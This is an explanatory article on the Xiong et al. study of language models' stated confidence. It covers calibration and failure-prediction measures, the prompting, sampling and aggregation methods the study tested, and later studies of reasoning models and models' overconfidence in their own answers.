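# Overconfidence in language models' stated confidence: the study by Xiong et al.

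## What the study asked and how it measured confidence

Xiong et al. (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked five language models how confident they were in their answers. The models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100% whether or not the answers were right, so the figures were little help in deciding which answers to trust.

Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, write false answers as fluently as true ones, so users need some other sign of how far to rely on an answer. One option is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. The probability it writes in reply, such as "85%", is its *stated* (or *verbalized*) confidence. Miao Xiong and six co-authors posted their study of stated confidence as a preprint in June 2023 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

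The study prints one complete exchange. The prompt requires an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100, with no explanation. The question is how many bolts of fiber a robe takes in total if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half as much white. The model's reply is "3, 85%".

Three is correct, but one answer can't show whether 85% was a good figure, because a model that deserves 85% confidence will still be wrong 15% of the time. (A single question can only disprove a confidence of 0% or 100%.) Judging the figure requires many answers, each with its stated confidence, and a definition of a good match between confidence and correctness.

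### Calibration and failure prediction

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. *Overconfidence* means that average confidence is higher than average accuracy. Calibration matters to anyone who wants to use a model's stated confidence in a calculation, such as the expected loss from acting on an answer.

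*Failure prediction* means using a model's stated confidence to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A company that wants to send doubtful answers to a human checker needs this. The confidence scores can all be 20 points too high and still be useful to the company, as long as wrong answers score lower than right ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

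$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, and $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. A score of zero is perfect. For failure prediction, the study uses *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random confidence scores give 0.5 on average, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

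Ten invented answers are enough to show how far these measures can come apart.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Each confidence level gets its own bin and holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. AUROC compares each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 3 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 8, and the other 10 are ties, which count as half a pair each. AUROC is therefore (3 + 5)/21, or about 0.38. The calibration error is modest, but the ranking is worse than chance because the 90% answers were right less often than the 80% ones.

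If the model had written 70% beside all ten answers, seven of which are right, ECE would drop to zero and AUROC would be exactly 0.5, because every pair would be a tie. The confidence figures would be perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out mistakes. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in practice when it compared several confidence signals on 842 test questions with a base rate of about 28%. Calibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.50 in nine of the ten subsets. It stayed near the base rate, which kept ECE low, but it separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

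The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It reflects both qualities, and a lower score is better. The ten answers in the table score 0.245, which is worse than the 0.21 the model would have scored by giving every answer the same 70% confidence.

Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the bins are chosen. If one answer in the table were changed so that all five at 80% were right, separate bins would have gaps of 0.20 at 80% and 0.30 at 90%, and ECE would be 0.25. If the same ten answers shared a single bin from 80% to 100%, average confidence would be 0.85 and accuracy 0.80, so ECE would be 0.05. It would be lower because the underconfidence at 80% would partly cancel the overconfidence at 90%.

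Stated confidence is especially prone to this problem because models favor a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the figures from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, clustered at values such as 90, 95 and 100. Small shifts in the bin boundaries therefore moved many answers at once, and the ECE estimates for 10 and 20 bins differed by up to about 13% in relative terms. In simulations, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) also found that binned ECE is a biased estimate of the true error, and that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. In a finite sample, the accuracy in a bin will differ from the average confidence by chance, and ECE counts every such gap as error. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave more accurate estimates than bins of equal width, but they help less when half the answers carry the same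 figure, because no boundary can meaningfully divide identical values. Small differences in ECE between two methods therefore deserve little weight, and a low ECE needs to be read alongside the AUROC.

### Why the authors wanted black-box methods

Researchers can ask a language model how confident it is, or they can estimate its confidence from token probabilities if they have access to them. The model computes these probabilities at each step, one for every possible next token. *White-box* methods use token probabilities or the model's internal activity, while *black-box* methods use only the text the model produces.

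The case for black-box methods was partly practical, because in mid-2023 companies sold access to models such as GPT-4 through interfaces (APIs) that returned text but not token probabilities. Access then improved for a while. OpenAI's guide *Using logprobs* (2023), dated 20 December, shows its chat API returning the log probability of each output token and of up to five candidates at each position. Access has since shrunk again, so the practical argument still applies to newer products. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes token probabilities as less and less uniformly available from closed models, and methods that depend on them can't be used with the newest release in several model families. Seven of the nine models in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) expose no token probabilities.

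A token probability also applies to a particular wording, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" give the same answer but split the probability between them, so a model could be nearly certain of the fact and still give each phrasing a low probability. Adding up the probabilities of the paraphrases works when there are few of them, but a complex claim has too many to list. Stated confidence is at least supposed to apply to the claim itself, however it is worded.

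Token probabilities can still be useful, and stated confidence isn't necessarily better. Xiong et al. compared the two on GPT-3, whose token probabilities they could access. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that which kind of confidence looks better can depend on the measure used, even for the same answers. Token probabilities also cluster near the top of the scale. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, the two models that exposed them put between 65% and 94% of their scores above 0.99.

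### Two earlier studies

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied white-box confidence estimates in models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated: the probability they gave to "(B)" tracked how often (B) was right. This was partly due to the format, because each option was a single token and so its probability wasn't split between different wordings of the same answer. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse.

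For questions without answer options, the researchers tested two methods, P(True) and P(IK). For P(True), they had the model answer a question, showed it that answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "True". With no examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%, but it improved with twenty examples. For P(IK), short for "I know", they added an output to the network and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia only, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic. But its Brier score was worse on arithmetic (0.194 against 0.151), and it was mostly underconfident outside trivia, so it could rank questions well while giving them the wrong probabilities.

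Kadavath and colleagues also tried training a model to write out its confidence as a percentage (0%, 10%, 20% and so on). Early experiments showed no major gains, so they set the idea aside but said it was worth returning to. They also found that a version of their model trained further on human feedback, as chat models are, looked badly miscalibrated until they rescaled its probabilities.

A few weeks earlier, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, had successfully taught GPT-3 to state its confidence in written figures by fine-tuning it (training it further). They created 21 kinds of arithmetic task, measured how often GPT-3 succeeded at each subtype, and used that success rate as the confidence label in about 10,000 training examples. The labels were crude, since even a correct "10 × 10 = 100" could be given a low confidence because GPT-3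 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

The training examples covered addition and subtraction. The test problems were of other kinds, and the habit carried over to them unevenly. On questions with several valid answers, such as naming any prime below 208, the stated figures had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.374 for the token probability of the answer (lower is better). On multiplication and division, where only one answer is right, token probability did better, scoring 0.104 against 0.155. This fits the argument about wording, since token probability did badly where the model could have given many correct answers.

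By the end of 2022, there was decent evidence that models have usable information about their own reliability, and that training can get them to express some of it in text. It was still unclear what confidence an off-the-shelf model would state without such training. Xiong et al. studied that question, as did Tian and colleagues in a concurrent 2023 paper.

### Models, questions and framework

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4; Meta's LLaMA 2 (70 billion parameters); and Vicuna (13 billion parameters), a fine-tuned version of the original LLaMA. The questions came from eight existing datasets.

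| Task type | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GSM8K and SVAMP, both math word problems |
| Commonsense | StrategyQA, Sports Understanding |
| Symbolic reasoning | Date Understanding, Object Counting |
| Professional knowledge | Professional Law, from MMLU |
| Ethics | Business Ethics, from MMLU |

Xiong et al. split the business of getting a confidence out of a model into three parts, which an experimenter can vary separately.

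- **Prompt.** The *vanilla* prompt is the one in the robe example. *Chain of thought* asks for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, and *Multi-Step* also wants a confidence for each step. *Self-Probing* puts a finished answer back to the model in a new query and asks how likely it is to be correct. *Top-K* asks for the model's K best guesses, each with a probability.
- **Sampling.** The experimenter can take one reply or several, usually five. The extra replies come from repeating the same prompt with some randomness switched on, from rewording the question, or from slipping in a misleading hint, such as a vague memory of some wrong answer.
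- **Aggregation.** Several replies have to become one number. *Consistency* is the share of replies that agree with a given answer. *Avg-Conf* weights that agreement by the stated confidences, and *Pair-Rank* works from the order of the guesses in repeated Top-K lists.

The robe exchange is the simplest case, with a vanilla prompt and a single reply, so there is nothing to aggregate. Separating prompting, sampling and aggregation lets the study test whether a poor confidence estimate comes from how the question was asked or from relying on one reply.

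Only the vanilla baseline covers all five models and all eight datasets. The comparison of prompts used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five datasets, the comparison of sampling methods used GPT-3.5, and the main comparison of aggregation rules used GPT-4 on six datasets. The paper's claims that a sampling method helps "LLMs" are therefore based mostly on results from GPT-3.5.

Every question in the study has a single correct answer, either an option letter or a short response such as a number. Both measures depend on this because they count each answer as either right or wrong. Xiong et al. left summarization and open-ended questions, where a reply can be partly right, to later work.

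## What models said when asked once

The confidence figures that Xiong et al. got with the vanilla prompt were mostly between 80% and 100%, and usually multiples of 5. Many of the answers given with 100% confidence were wrong. Xiong et al. suggest that the models were copying the way people talk about confidence.

The averages over the eight datasets were as follows.

| Model | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (0.5 is chance) |
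|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

For the first four models, stated confidence was nearly useless for identifying mistakes. GPT-4 did better, but one dataset raised its average considerably. Its AUROC was 0.81 on the school word problems of GSM8K and between 0.52 and 0.68 on the other seven datasets, with an average of 0.60 across those seven. GPT-4 also had its worst ECE, 0.31, on GSM8K. Its stated confidence there was much too high, though it tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

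Xiong et al. conclude that both measures improve as models become more capable. The table roughly shows this, but a more capable model also gets more answers right, which lowers an overconfident model's ECE even if it still states 90% confidence in every answer.

### Accuracy changed more than confidence

The vanilla prompt made this problem worse because it didn't allow models to explain their answers. The models of 2023 were bad at multi-step arithmetic when they couldn't write out the steps, and GPT-3.5 solved only 28% of the GSM8K problems with this prompt. With the chain-of-thought prompt it solved 80.3%, and its ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.10. But its AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to 0.55, which means its confidence scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

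The published scores also show that stated confidence varied little. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin. The table lists this maximum for GPT-3.5 as the "ceiling".

| Dataset | Vanilla accuracy | Vanilla ceiling | Chain-of-thought accuracy | Chain-of-thought ceiling | Top-K accuracy | Top-K ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
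| GSM8K | 28% | 94% | 80% | 90% | 23% | 42% |
| Date Understanding | 47% | 95% | 73% | 96% | 33% | 59% |
| StrategyQA | 66% | 92% | 68% | 90% | 61% | 75% |
| Professional Law | 46% | 90% | 52% | 89% | 42% | 59% |
| Business Ethics | 67% | 90% | 61% | 91% | 67% | 79% |

With the vanilla and chain-of-thought prompts, the upper limit on average stated confidence is about 90% or a little higher on every dataset, regardless of accuracy. The true averages were probably close to that limit, since Xiong et al. report that stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100% with chain of thought too. On Business Ethics, where chain of thought lowered accuracy, ECE rose from 0.23 to 0.30. When a model states about 90% confidence for every answer, its ECE mostly reflects how hard the questions are.

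In the most extreme case, GPT-4 with chain of thought got 93.6% of the GSM8K problems right and gave 100% confidence on every answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was very low, at 0.064, but its confidence couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones because it never varied.

Xiong et al. make this point about chain of thought themselves. They also credit Top-K's lower ECE largely to better accuracy, but their results rule that out. GPT-3.5 was less accurate with Top-K than with the vanilla prompt on four of the five datasets, and no more accurate on the fifth. On GSM8K, its average confidence with Top-K was at most 42%, so it must have stated lower confidence than with the vanilla prompt.

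The size of the drop is less certain because the paper gives two sets of Top-K results for two of the datasets. In a second table, ECE is 0.398 instead of 0.196 on GSM8K, and 0.401 instead of 0.261 on Date Understanding. With those figures, the ceilings would be 63% and 73%, still far below the vanilla ones, but Top-K's average ECE would be 0.246 instead of 0.178, about the same as chain of thought's.

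### The other prompts

Top-K makes the model list alternatives before settling on one answer. On GPT-3.5, it raised average AUROC to about 0.65, from about 0.56 with either the vanilla or the chain-of-thought prompt. But the Top-K prompt also rules out explanations, which kept accuracy on GSM8K low.

With Multi-Step, the experimenter multiplies the model's confidences in the separate steps:

$$C_{\text{multi-step}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} C_i$$

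Multiplying ten step confidences of 95% gives about 60%, well below the usual range. But the result depends on how finely the model divides its work. The same solution written as five steps at 95% would get 77%. Multiplying also treats the steps as independent and assumes that one wrong step makes the answer wrong. On GPT-3.5, Multi-Step had about the same average ECE as plain chain of thought, about 0.24, but raised average AUROC from 0.55 to 0.60. On GSM8K it more than doubled the ECE, from 0.10 to 0.22.

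No prompt won on every dataset and model. Top-K did best overall on GPT-3.5, while Self-Probing had the most consistent advantage on GPT-4.

Xiong et al. also tried beginning ChatGPT's chain-of-thought prompt with either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT". ECE was 0.274 for the confident version and 0.281 for the cautious one, and AUROC was 0.568 and 0.595, respectively. The two distributions of stated confidence looked almost the same.

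Other changes of wording can matter more, even when the meaning stays the same. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) took the answers that DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had given to 99 trivia questions and asked again, in equivalent words, how confident the models were. Stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed the 80% mark, so a user who accepted only answers above 80% would have treated them differently.

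### A more favorable study

Top-K came from *Just Ask for Calibration* by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), who viewed stated confidence more favorably. They found stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own answer probabilities, often with half the ECE. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Three of these five were also in the study by Xiong et al., so the choice of models explains only part of the disagreement, and the baseline and the questions explain more.

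Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with an estimate of the model's own probabilities. To get this estimate, they asked each question ten times and took the share of replies that gave the most common answer. The estimate was poorly calibrated, as the GPT-4 results show.

| GPT-4's ECE | Ten-sample baseline | One guess, stated confidence | Four guesses, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
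| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence beat the baseline everywhere in this table, but with a single guess it was well calibrated only on trivia. On the other two datasets its ECE was 0.20 and 0.35, no better than the 0.18 that Xiong et al. reported for GPT-4. The comparison is rough, because Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average of "(squared)" gaps. The two studies' figures are closer than their conclusions suggest. Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence was better than an alternative, while Xiong et al. asked whether it was good enough to rely on.

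The questions in *Just Ask for Calibration* also test factual recall, where banning explanations should lower accuracy only slightly. The paper found that chain of thought made no noticeable difference to calibration. This fits the explanation above, since written reasoning can't improve ECE by raising accuracy if the model either knows the fact or doesn't. The paper leaves open whether its results would hold for arithmetic and other reasoning.

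Their results are less informative about failure prediction. The "AUC" they report is accuracy on the most confident answers, averaged over all possible cutoffs, rather than AUROC. A model that knows more trivia will therefore score higher even if its confidence figures rank its answers no better.

Later tests of Top-K gave conflicting results. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, a benchmark of twelve models, found that it could reduce overconfidence. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, tried it with four guesses on four models and two trivia datasets, and it raised ECE in all eight comparisons. This may be partly because their baseline prompt already had the models reason about the question and then about their own confidence, whereas the vanilla prompt of 2023 allowed neither. Their version of Multi-Step, which kept the model's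 final figure instead of multiplying the figures from each step, lowered ECE in seven of the eight comparisons.

### Longer reasoning

Yoon and colleagues mainly studied reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. These models often try an approach, express doubt about it, then go back and check an alternative. The researchers compared six of them with non-reasoning models built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. Two of the six datasets were trivia, where reasoning does little for accuracy, so the researchers could separate improvements in stated confidence from improvements in accuracy.

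Each model had to reason about the question, assess its confidence, and then choose one of ten labels, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). In 33 of the 36 pairings of model and dataset, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure; the authors count AUROC as one of these measures. The count of 33 deserves slightly less weight because the printed scores for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking, are identical throughout the main results, probably because of a copying error.

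Other pairs show the effect where better accuracy can't explain it. On NonambigQA, one of the trivia sets, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its counterpart GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, the researchers edited the chains of thought of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They then had the model answer TriviaQA questions again from the edited text.

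| What the model's reasoning contained | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| No passage assessing its own confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| No phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| Nothing | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and the backtracking worsened expected calibration error (ECE) the most, while accuracy hardly changed. Removing explicit reflection on confidence had much less effect. Without phrases such as "maybe", the model became more overconfident, but its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Its stated confidence was almost always 95% or 65%, and its answers were generally right at 95% and wrong at 65%.

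Non-reasoning models also improved when the prompt included three examples of this style of thinking. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. But simply making reasoning models write more, by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning, didn't reliably improve calibration.

Yoon and colleagues repeated the trivia experiments with a plain number in place of the ten labels, which is closer to what Xiong et al. had asked for in 2023. Most of the reasoning models' advantage in ECE disappeared. R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.184 on TriviaQA, against 0.195 for its non-reasoning counterpart, and reasoning models had worse ECE in three of the eight comparisons. But their AUROC was higher in all eight. Chain of thought had earlier done the opposite for GPT-3.5, lowering ECE without improving the ranking of answers. Longer reasoning therefore seems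 to make stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but calibration still depends heavily on the scale the model is given.

The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of question either. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, tested the same Qwen pair by asking for a plain percentage. On competition mathematics, ECE fell from 0.752 to 0.240, but this is partly because accuracy rose from 10% to 66%. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the reasoning version had the higher ECE, 0.702 against 0.623. It also declined to answer far fewer questions, but its ECE was still higher on the questions that both versions attempted, at 0.640 against 0.591. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 did improve on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.324 against 0.515 for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3.

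### Whose answer it is

Self-Probing is based on the observation that people often find mistakes more easily in someone else's work than in their own. Xiong et al. therefore had the model judge its finished answer in a separate chat session, after brief reasoning. This changes several things at once: the model no longer has the earlier conversation, it reasons before giving a confidence figure, and the answer appears in the user's message.

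Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, came close to isolating the last of these. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and placed the same answer either in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They then asked the model for its confidence in that answer. They tested six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and used each of the four options as the answer.

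The models stated higher confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own. The paper's headline figure, up to 26% more confidence, is the average over the six models when they chose among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". When they gave percentages, the average difference was 18 points, ranging from 1.5 for the larger Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with a difference of 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases. The effect also appeared on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without answer options.

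Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking how likely it is to be right. In their main experiment this lowered the average ECE of stated percentages from 0.608 to 0.429. Part of that gain was automatic, because three of every four answers were wrong and anything that lowered confidence across the board would have reduced ECE. The paper gives no AUROC, and its authors saw no clear difference in how confidence shifted for right and wrong answers, so the change may do little for failure prediction. One prompt also asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", which could explain some of the effect.

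Even so, the result could explain why Self-Probing helped GPT-4, and why the fresh session might matter. Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT for its confidence in a second turn of the same chat, where its answer still appeared as its own. ECE was 0.131 on TriviaQA and 0.340 on SciQ, compared with 0.068 and 0.234 when ChatGPT gave its answer and confidence together.

Asking models to review their answers has had mixed results. Zeng and colleagues used a two-round dialogue, which lowered the ECE of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics from 0.760 to 0.422 but raised that of DeepSeek-R1 on SimpleQA from 0.324 to 0.551. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a model's checks on its own answers were reliable in some settings and unstable in others, and sometimes did worse than simple likelihood-based measures. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues,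 asking the model to judge its finished answer in a separate call raised Claude Sonnet 5's AUROC from 0.937 to 0.959 and lowered DeepSeek Flash's from 0.956 to 0.920. Each model had made fewer than ten mistakes, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

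## Whether repeated answers reveal more than a stated number

A model that states about 90% confidence on nearly every question may still change its answer when a user asks again. If it answers a word problem five times with 42, 42, 42, 36 and 40, the disagreement suggests uncertainty that its stated confidence may not reflect. Xiong et al. tested three ways of getting repeated answers.

To get several answers to each question, Xiong et al. repeated the same prompt (*Self-Random*), reworded the question (*Paraphrasing*) or added a hint that pointed to a random answer (*Misleading*). For Self-Random, they set the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to 0.7. Misleading is based on how people respond when someone contradicts them. They tend to keep their answer if they are sure of it and waver if they are guessing.

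The twelve hints ranged from "I vaguely remember the answer is" to "Wikipedia claims that the answer is". Xiong et al. say the weakly worded hints worked best, but their results on StrategyQA barely support this. AUROC was 0.620 with weak hints, 0.614 with confident ones and 0.608 with hints that cited a source. ECE was slightly worse with weak hints, at 0.197 against 0.195 and 0.182.

The simplest way to turn several replies into one confidence figure is consistency:

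$$\text{Consistency}(a) = \frac{m_a}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of replies and $m_a$ is the number that give answer $a$. In the example, three of the five replies are 42, so 42 has a consistency of 0.60.

### What five replies added

The main test of sampling used GPT-3.5 on five datasets. The methods that sampled five replies all used the chain-of-thought prompt and measured confidence by how consistent the replies were. The single-reply methods used the model's stated confidence.

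| Method | Replies | AUROC, GSM8K | AUROC, Professional Law | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1 | 0.548 | 0.522 | 0.564 | 0.250 |
| Top-K | 1 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.652 | 0.178 |
| Self-Random | 5 | 0.927 | 0.656 | 0.730 | 0.187 |
| Misleading | 5 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.696 | 0.173 |
| Paraphrasing | 5 | 0.744 | 0.608 | 0.692 | 0.243 |

Repeating the prompt turned a nearly useless confidence score into a very good one on GSM8K's math problems, but it helped much less on law questions. Excluding GSM8K, Self-Random's average AUROC is 0.68, which is still well above the 0.56 of a single chain-of-thought reply but almost the same as the 0.67 of a single Top-K reply.

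The format of the questions probably explains much of this. A wrong calculation can end in any number, so wrong answers to a math problem tend to differ. A law question has four options, so two blind guesses will agree a quarter of the time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar difference in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. In all six combinations of model and prompt, agreement among 50 samples tracked correctness more closely on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, than on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. *DirEAG* (2026) also found that agreement was a strong way to rank answers in mathematics, whereas the raw confidence from a Top-K prompt could stay high when the chosen answer was wrong.

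Xiong et al. write that measuring consistency across five replies "consistently outperform[s]" a single stated confidence, which overstates their results. One Top-K reply had a slightly lower average ECE than five Self-Random replies, 0.178 against 0.187, although Self-Random would do better by the Top-K average of 0.246 that the paper prints elsewhere. On GSM8K, paraphrasing did much worse than a single chain-of-thought reply, with an ECE of 0.352 against 0.101. The paper doesn't explain why, but some rewordings may have changed the correct answer by leaving out a number or condition.

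Xiong et al. tried up to 13 replies with the Misleading method. AUROC improved with more replies and then leveled off. ECE didn't always improve with more replies, and on Business Ethics it was best with about four.

### Adding the stated confidences

Consistency ignores the confidence figures that come with the replies. It is also coarse, since five replies allow only six values from 0 to 1. Avg-Conf addresses both problems by weighting each reply by its stated confidence $C_i$:

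$$\text{Avg-Conf}(a) = \frac{\sum_{i\,:\,\text{reply } i \text{ gives } a} C_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} C_i}$$

Suppose a model gives the answers 42, 42, 42, 36 and 40 with stated confidences of 90, 95, 85, 80 and 70. The confidences for 42 add up to 270 and all five add up to 420, so 42 gets 270/420, or about 0.64. That is only slightly more than its consistency of 0.60 (three of five answers), because the stated confidences are all high and fairly similar.

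Avg-Conf depends only on the relative sizes of the stated confidences, not on their average, so halving all five figures would leave the result at 0.64. If all five replies agree, the result is 1 even when the model states 50% each time. Avg-Conf can therefore correct for a model that inflates all its figures equally, but it doesn't reflect doubt that the model states in every reply.

On GPT-3.5, replacing consistency with Avg-Conf lowered Self-Random's average ECE from 0.187 to 0.148 and raised its average AUROC from 0.730 to 0.745. Most of the AUROC gain came from StrategyQA, where the score rose from 0.608 to 0.662. On GSM8K, however, ECE worsened from 0.063 to 0.093.

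### Inferring probabilities from the order of guesses

Pair-Rank drops the stated figures and uses only the order of the guesses in repeated Top-K lists. Xiong et al. reasoned that a model might rank two answers correctly even if it exaggerates its confidence in both. The method assigns a probability to every answer that appears in the lists, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. It assumes that answer $u$ comes before answer $v$ with probability

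$$P(u \text{ before } v) = \frac{P(u)}{P(u)+P(v)}$$

Pair-Rank then finds the probabilities that make the observed rankings most likely. Statisticians use the same formula to rate sports teams from match results.

Five lists might contain only the answers A and B, with A first in four of them. Since P(A) and P(B) add up to 1, the chance of A coming first is P(A), and the likelihood of the five lists is proportional to P(A)⁴ × (1 − P(A)). This likelihood is highest at P(A) = 0.8, so A gets 80% and B gets 20%.

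The formula assumes that a model writes each list independently, drawing answers at random without replacement according to the probabilities it gives them. A model that gives A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance would then put A first in about 60% of its lists.

But the Top-K prompt asks for the best guesses, with the most likely one first. A model with a 60% preference for A that followed this instruction perfectly would put A first every time. The likelihood would then keep rising as P(A) approached 1, so Pair-Rank would turn the 60% into near certainty, with the exact figure depending on when the fitting procedure stopped. The assumption also requires the remaining answers to keep their relative odds whatever the first guess was, but a model's earlier guesses can affect its later ones. For example, it may choose the next guess to contrast with the first. And because the listed answers share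 all the probability, Pair-Rank leaves none for a correct answer that the model never listed.

An unrealistic assumption can still produce useful numbers, so the test is how well the method performs.

### Reading the GPT-4 results

Xiong et al. compared the three rules on GPT-4, using the Top-K prompt and Self-Random sampling. The averages in the last row come from the six scores above them.

| Dataset | ECE, consistency | ECE, Avg-Conf | ECE, Pair-Rank | AUROC, consistency | AUROC, Avg-Conf | AUROC, Pair-Rank |
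|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.048 | 0.100 | 0.074 | 0.844 | 0.410 | 0.803 |
| Professional Law | 0.211 | 0.144 | 0.153 | 0.662 | 0.680 | 0.665 |
| Date Understanding | 0.060 | 0.077 | 0.085 | 0.689 | 0.727 | 0.674 |
| Sports Understanding | 0.134 | 0.106 | 0.028 | 0.603 | 0.648 | 0.619 |
| StrategyQA | 0.135 | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.654 | 0.705 | 0.621 |
| Business Ethics | 0.132 | 0.202 | 0.038 | 0.563 | 0.844 | 0.676 |
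| Average | 0.120 | 0.115 | 0.069 | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.676 |

Pair-Rank's average ECE of 0.069 is clearly the best. The 0.028 that the paper highlights is Pair-Rank's score on Sports Understanding alone. Questions in that dataset and in StrategyQA, where Pair-Rank scored 0.035, have only two possible answers, so a list of guesses can easily cover both. On law questions, its ECE was 0.153, slightly worse than Avg-Conf's.

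The paper lists an average ECE of 0.148 for Avg-Conf, but the six scores average about 0.115. The listed figure is probably a copying error, since it matches Avg-Conf's average for GPT-3.5 in another table. It makes Avg-Conf look worse calibrated than consistency, when Avg-Conf is slightly better calibrated according to the six scores.

Xiong et al. recommend Avg-Conf for failure prediction because it had the highest AUROC on five of the six datasets. But its average is no better than consistency's, because it scored 0.410 on GSM8K, which is worse than chance. Without GSM8K, Avg-Conf averages 0.72, against 0.63 for consistency and 0.65 for Pair-Rank. The GSM8K score is hard to explain, because the same rule scored 0.925 on that dataset with GPT-3.5. It could be another error in the table or a result of using Top-K on problems that need written working. The low score is a reason to test this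 combination before relying on it to catch arithmetic mistakes.

### The recommended recipe and its cost

For practical use, Xiong et al. recommend the Top-K prompt with Self-Random sampling. They suggest Pair-Rank when the exact probability matters, as in calculating an expected loss, and Avg-Conf for detecting errors. They chose Top-K partly because it takes fewer queries than Self-Probing, which needs a second query to judge each answer. They chose Self-Random because it is simple and the sampling methods performed similarly.

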